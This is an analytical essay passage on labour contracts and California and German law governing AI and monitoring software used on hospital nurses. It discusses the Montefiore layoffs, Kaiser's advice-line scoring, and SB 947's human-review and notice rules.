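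About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on October 26, 2026, that runs until October 2029. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) lists among the contract's terms the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. The hospital's owner mentioned only wages and benefits in its statement. The link to staffing ratios could make this clause the easiest of the three to enforce. Suppose the hospital installs software that watches patients for falls, and the hospital then assigns each nurse seven patients instead of five. If the clause forbids that, an arbitrator can again identify the violation by counting patients.

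Kaiser Permanente and the California Nurses Association were still negotiating in September 2026, and the monitoring of advice-line nurses was in dispute. The usual clause banning discipline based on data alone might change nothing for these nurses, because Kaiser already says that people review what its tools produce. The usual requirement of advance notice would not help with measures already in use. The nurses would gain more from a clause that required Kaiser to publish the formula for their monthly score, or one that excluded call length from the score.

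| Employer | Nurses covered | What the union says it won | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCA, 17 hospitals (2024) | More than 8,500 | A say in how hospitals introduce new technology | Whether HCA can go ahead over nurses' objections |
| Montefiore and Mount Sinai (2026) | About 10,500 | Protections on AI | Whether they cover monitoring |
| Allegheny General (2026) | About 1,500 | Protection of staffing ratios and clinical judgment | Whether they cover monitoring |
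| Kaiser advice lines | No new agreement as of September 2026 | – | Whether call times will count |

The public evidence on the three signed agreements shows little more than that the clauses exist. The descriptions come from the unions, which have an interest in presenting the agreements as victories, and none of the descriptions quotes the clause. Hsu says that in its wider campaign the nurses' union has got some hospitals to negotiate over these systems but has not been able to stop hospitals from using them altogether.

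### Twelve nurses at Montefiore

Within months, a dispute at Montefiore tested one of the New York clauses. It involved twelve utilization review nurses who worked for the hospital rather than an insurer. They read patients' charts and tried to persuade insurers to cover the care doctors had ordered.

When the nurses returned from the strike in February, they had to use a Datavant tool that shortens the process of sending patients' information to insurers. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that they expected to use it only to help clear the strike backlog, but managers told them to keep using it after the caseload returned to normal. On May 28 the hospital wrote to all twelve nurses that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked there for 39 years, writes in Bronx Times' *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s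 not good for patients* that the layoffs took effect on September 1 and that two doctors and the software replaced the nurses.

In NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a union official said Montefiore had violated its new contract by laying off twelve nurses. The nurses wanted Montefiore to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI, nurses’ union says* (2026) reports that Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and said the software was a nonclinical program for paperwork. One of the nurses said managers had told them it wasn't AI, although Datavant's website describes it as an AI platform.

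An arbitrator's decision would depend on the clause's wording, which the union's statement does not give. If the clause forbids replacing nurses with AI, Montefiore can argue that the program isn't AI, or that the two doctors are the replacement. If it covers any new technology, the first argument fails. A city council member who supports the nurses says the contract requires "meaningful discussion" of such plans. If that is all it requires, the nurses might win after their department has closed and receive only an order to hold the discussion.

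The layoffs went ahead while the two sides were still arguing, so the clause did not delay them, whatever an arbitrator might later decide. A contract would have to suspend the change until the dispute is over to have that effect. The outcome also matters to patients, because these nurses' job was to contest denials, and many doctors say they have no staff time to appeal them.

### Germany's rule of prior agreement

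German law puts the agreement before the technology. In most private companies, employees can elect a works council, and under the Works Constitution Act the employer needs its consent to introduce technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads this to include any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If a private hospital's new record system logs which nurse answered which alert and when, the hospital needs the council's agreement even if managers promise never to look at the log. (Public and church hospitals have separate staff councils under their own rules.)

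The works council and the hospital can settle which data the system keeps, who sees them, and whether managers may use them in discipline. If they can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides, so the council can't block a system forever and the hospital can't impose its last offer. If the hospital switches the system on without agreement, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

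The rule extends well beyond cameras and badges. The German Red Cross's blood donation service ran a Facebook page where donors could post comments, and some complained about how staff had handled the needle. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court held that letting donors post there required the works council's consent, because the posts gave the employer information about how its staff performed. In 2024, by contrast, a Hamburg court let an employer permit the use of ChatGPT without such consent, because employees used their own accounts and the employer could not see what they did.

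Courts can also reject what a conciliation board has approved. At an insurance company, a board imposed a scheme under which software continuously recorded claims handlers' output and compared them with one another. Germany's Federal Labour Court struck it down in 2017 as too serious an intrusion on their privacy. Kaiser's advice nurses were monitored in a similar way, but no American court could have struck down such a scheme on that ground in a private workplace merely because a union objected.

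Still, the works council's rights give an individual nurse only limited protection. In 2023 the same court ruled that judges may consider openly recorded video of deliberate misconduct even if the recording broke data protection law, and that a works agreement cannot forbid them to do so. The result resembles that of the Anheuser-Busch case. However, a nurse who was slow for a good reason has not committed deliberate misconduct and could explain the delay.

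### California's SB 947

Unions in California asked the legislature for protection that would not depend on a contract. One earlier bill, SB 7, would have regulated software used in hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and required employers to notify workers before using it. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

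SB 947, which he signed on September 30, 2026, is much narrower. It takes effect on July 1, 2027, and its main duties concern only discipline and dismissal. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system for either. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied on the software and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the software used. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

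The act lets the reviewer check the output against other evidence, such as personnel files or work product, or against the data that produced it. Holland & Knight describe the check as requiring other evidence, which is stricter than the text. Suppose the software flags our nurse as slow, and her manager opens the log, sees eleven minutes and confirms the finding. The hospital has arguably complied, although nobody has learned about the loose sensor. The nurse could reply that the output was misleading, but the act does not require the reviewer to speak to her before deciding.

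An earlier version would have protected her better because it required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a California Legislature analysis. Her right to data also shrank. SB 7 would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their own data used in a decision, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California 2026 Employment Law Update*. In spring 2026, SB 947 still gave them access to data that a system had collected or used, according to the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement (2026). The enacted version gives them a "description" of the data the software used. If that description is only "alert response times, March to May", she can't use it to find the eleven minutes.

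The word "primarily" may cause the most disputes. If a hospital disciplines a nurse over the dashboard's finding and two late arrivals, it can argue that the software was one factor among several and that it therefore owes her no notice or description. Once it is established that the employer used such a system to discipline her, the act requires the employer to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But a nurse who receives no notice may never suspect that software was involved.

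Much of what Kaiser's nurses complain about may also fall outside the act. The act does not define "disciplinary decision", and a lower monthly score or an uncomfortable meeting may not count as one. It does not limit what an employer may record. It covers the University of California, which runs several large hospitals, only if the university's regents agree.

The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a hospital, although a court can also award punitive damages. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor enforces the act, and its text doesn't expressly let employees sue. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to document each human review. These records may help nurses, since a written review that never mentions the patient would be good evidence that nobody asked about her.

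### The ban on inferring emotions

From January 2027, a companion law, AB 1883, prohibits California employers from using surveillance tools that rely on AI to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, or that collect data from her nervous system (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026). It became law on September 30 (CalMatters, *AB 1883*, 2026). An earlier version of the bill also covered inferences from a worker's gait and inferences about whether she was engaging in protected activity, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

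The restriction on emotion recognition would most obviously apply to software like the kind Kaiser tested and discontinued, which rated empathy and tone in nurses' voices. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists tone of voice, facial expression and heart rate among the data that emotion recognition uses. If Kaiser brought the tool back, it could argue that the software rates how a nurse sounds to a patient, not what she feels. That argument is weak when the rating is called empathy, but it might hold for a tool that measures only how fast and how loudly she speaks.

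California's law may not cover software that counts sympathetic phrases in a transcript. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law as a ban on predicting emotions from biometric data, which a transcript does not contain, but Barnes & Thornburg's account includes no such limit. The European Union has banned inferring workers' emotions from biometric data since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover text. The European rule would therefore allow a hospital to keep scoring whether a nurse said "take care", and the Californian one might too.

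The law permits other surveillance, including call recording and location tracking. The penalty is again at most $500 per violation, and legislators removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*. Even so, a ban on a type of tool is easier to enforce than a rule about how much a manager may rely on it, because an inspector only has to find out what the software does and whether the hospital uses it.

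### What employers object to

The most practical objection to requiring notice is delay. Suppose a fault makes a hospital's sepsis software miss two patients a week, and a contract requires 90 days' notice of any new version. The software would miss about 26 more patients before the hospital could install a corrected version. But nurses need notice mainly because of what the software records about them, not what it tells them about patients. A contract could let the hospital install the new version immediately but forbid managers to use the data it collects about staff until both sides agree on how it may be used.

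Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that workplaces with a works council, which represents employees, had less digital technology on average. Where many of the jobs were physically demanding, however, works councils appeared to encourage it. Nursing is physically demanding, so this may apply to hospitals. But the study covered the whole economy, and having less technology is not necessarily worse if some of what the councils kept out was surveillance. The study also did not examine whether agreements on monitoring changed anyone's professional decisions.

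Employers also say they need monitoring data to protect patients. They do need it when a drug cabinet's log shows missing morphine, and few clauses would stop them from acting on it. The UPS contract makes an exception for dishonesty, and a hospital contract could do the same for theft, false records and immediate danger to patients. In other cases, a ban on discipline based on data alone requires the hospital to investigate, which it should do anyway before deciding that a nurse is careless.

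The last objection is about fairness between colleagues. One dashboard may time a nurse with a union contract, a therapist without one and a nurse from an agency, but only the first can file a grievance. A hospital can fix this by offering everyone the same terms, and legislators can set a minimum for all, as SB 947 does. California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* (2026) records that the association opposed the bill through a coalition.

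SB 947 could reverse the inequality. It does not apply to employees whose union contract explicitly waives it, sets their pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The act does not specify how much protection is enough. A union might reasonably waive the act in return for a clause with fast arbitration and full access to data. But if it accepted a discussion committee instead, perhaps in exchange for higher pay, its members would have weaker protection against the dashboard than the therapist without a union.
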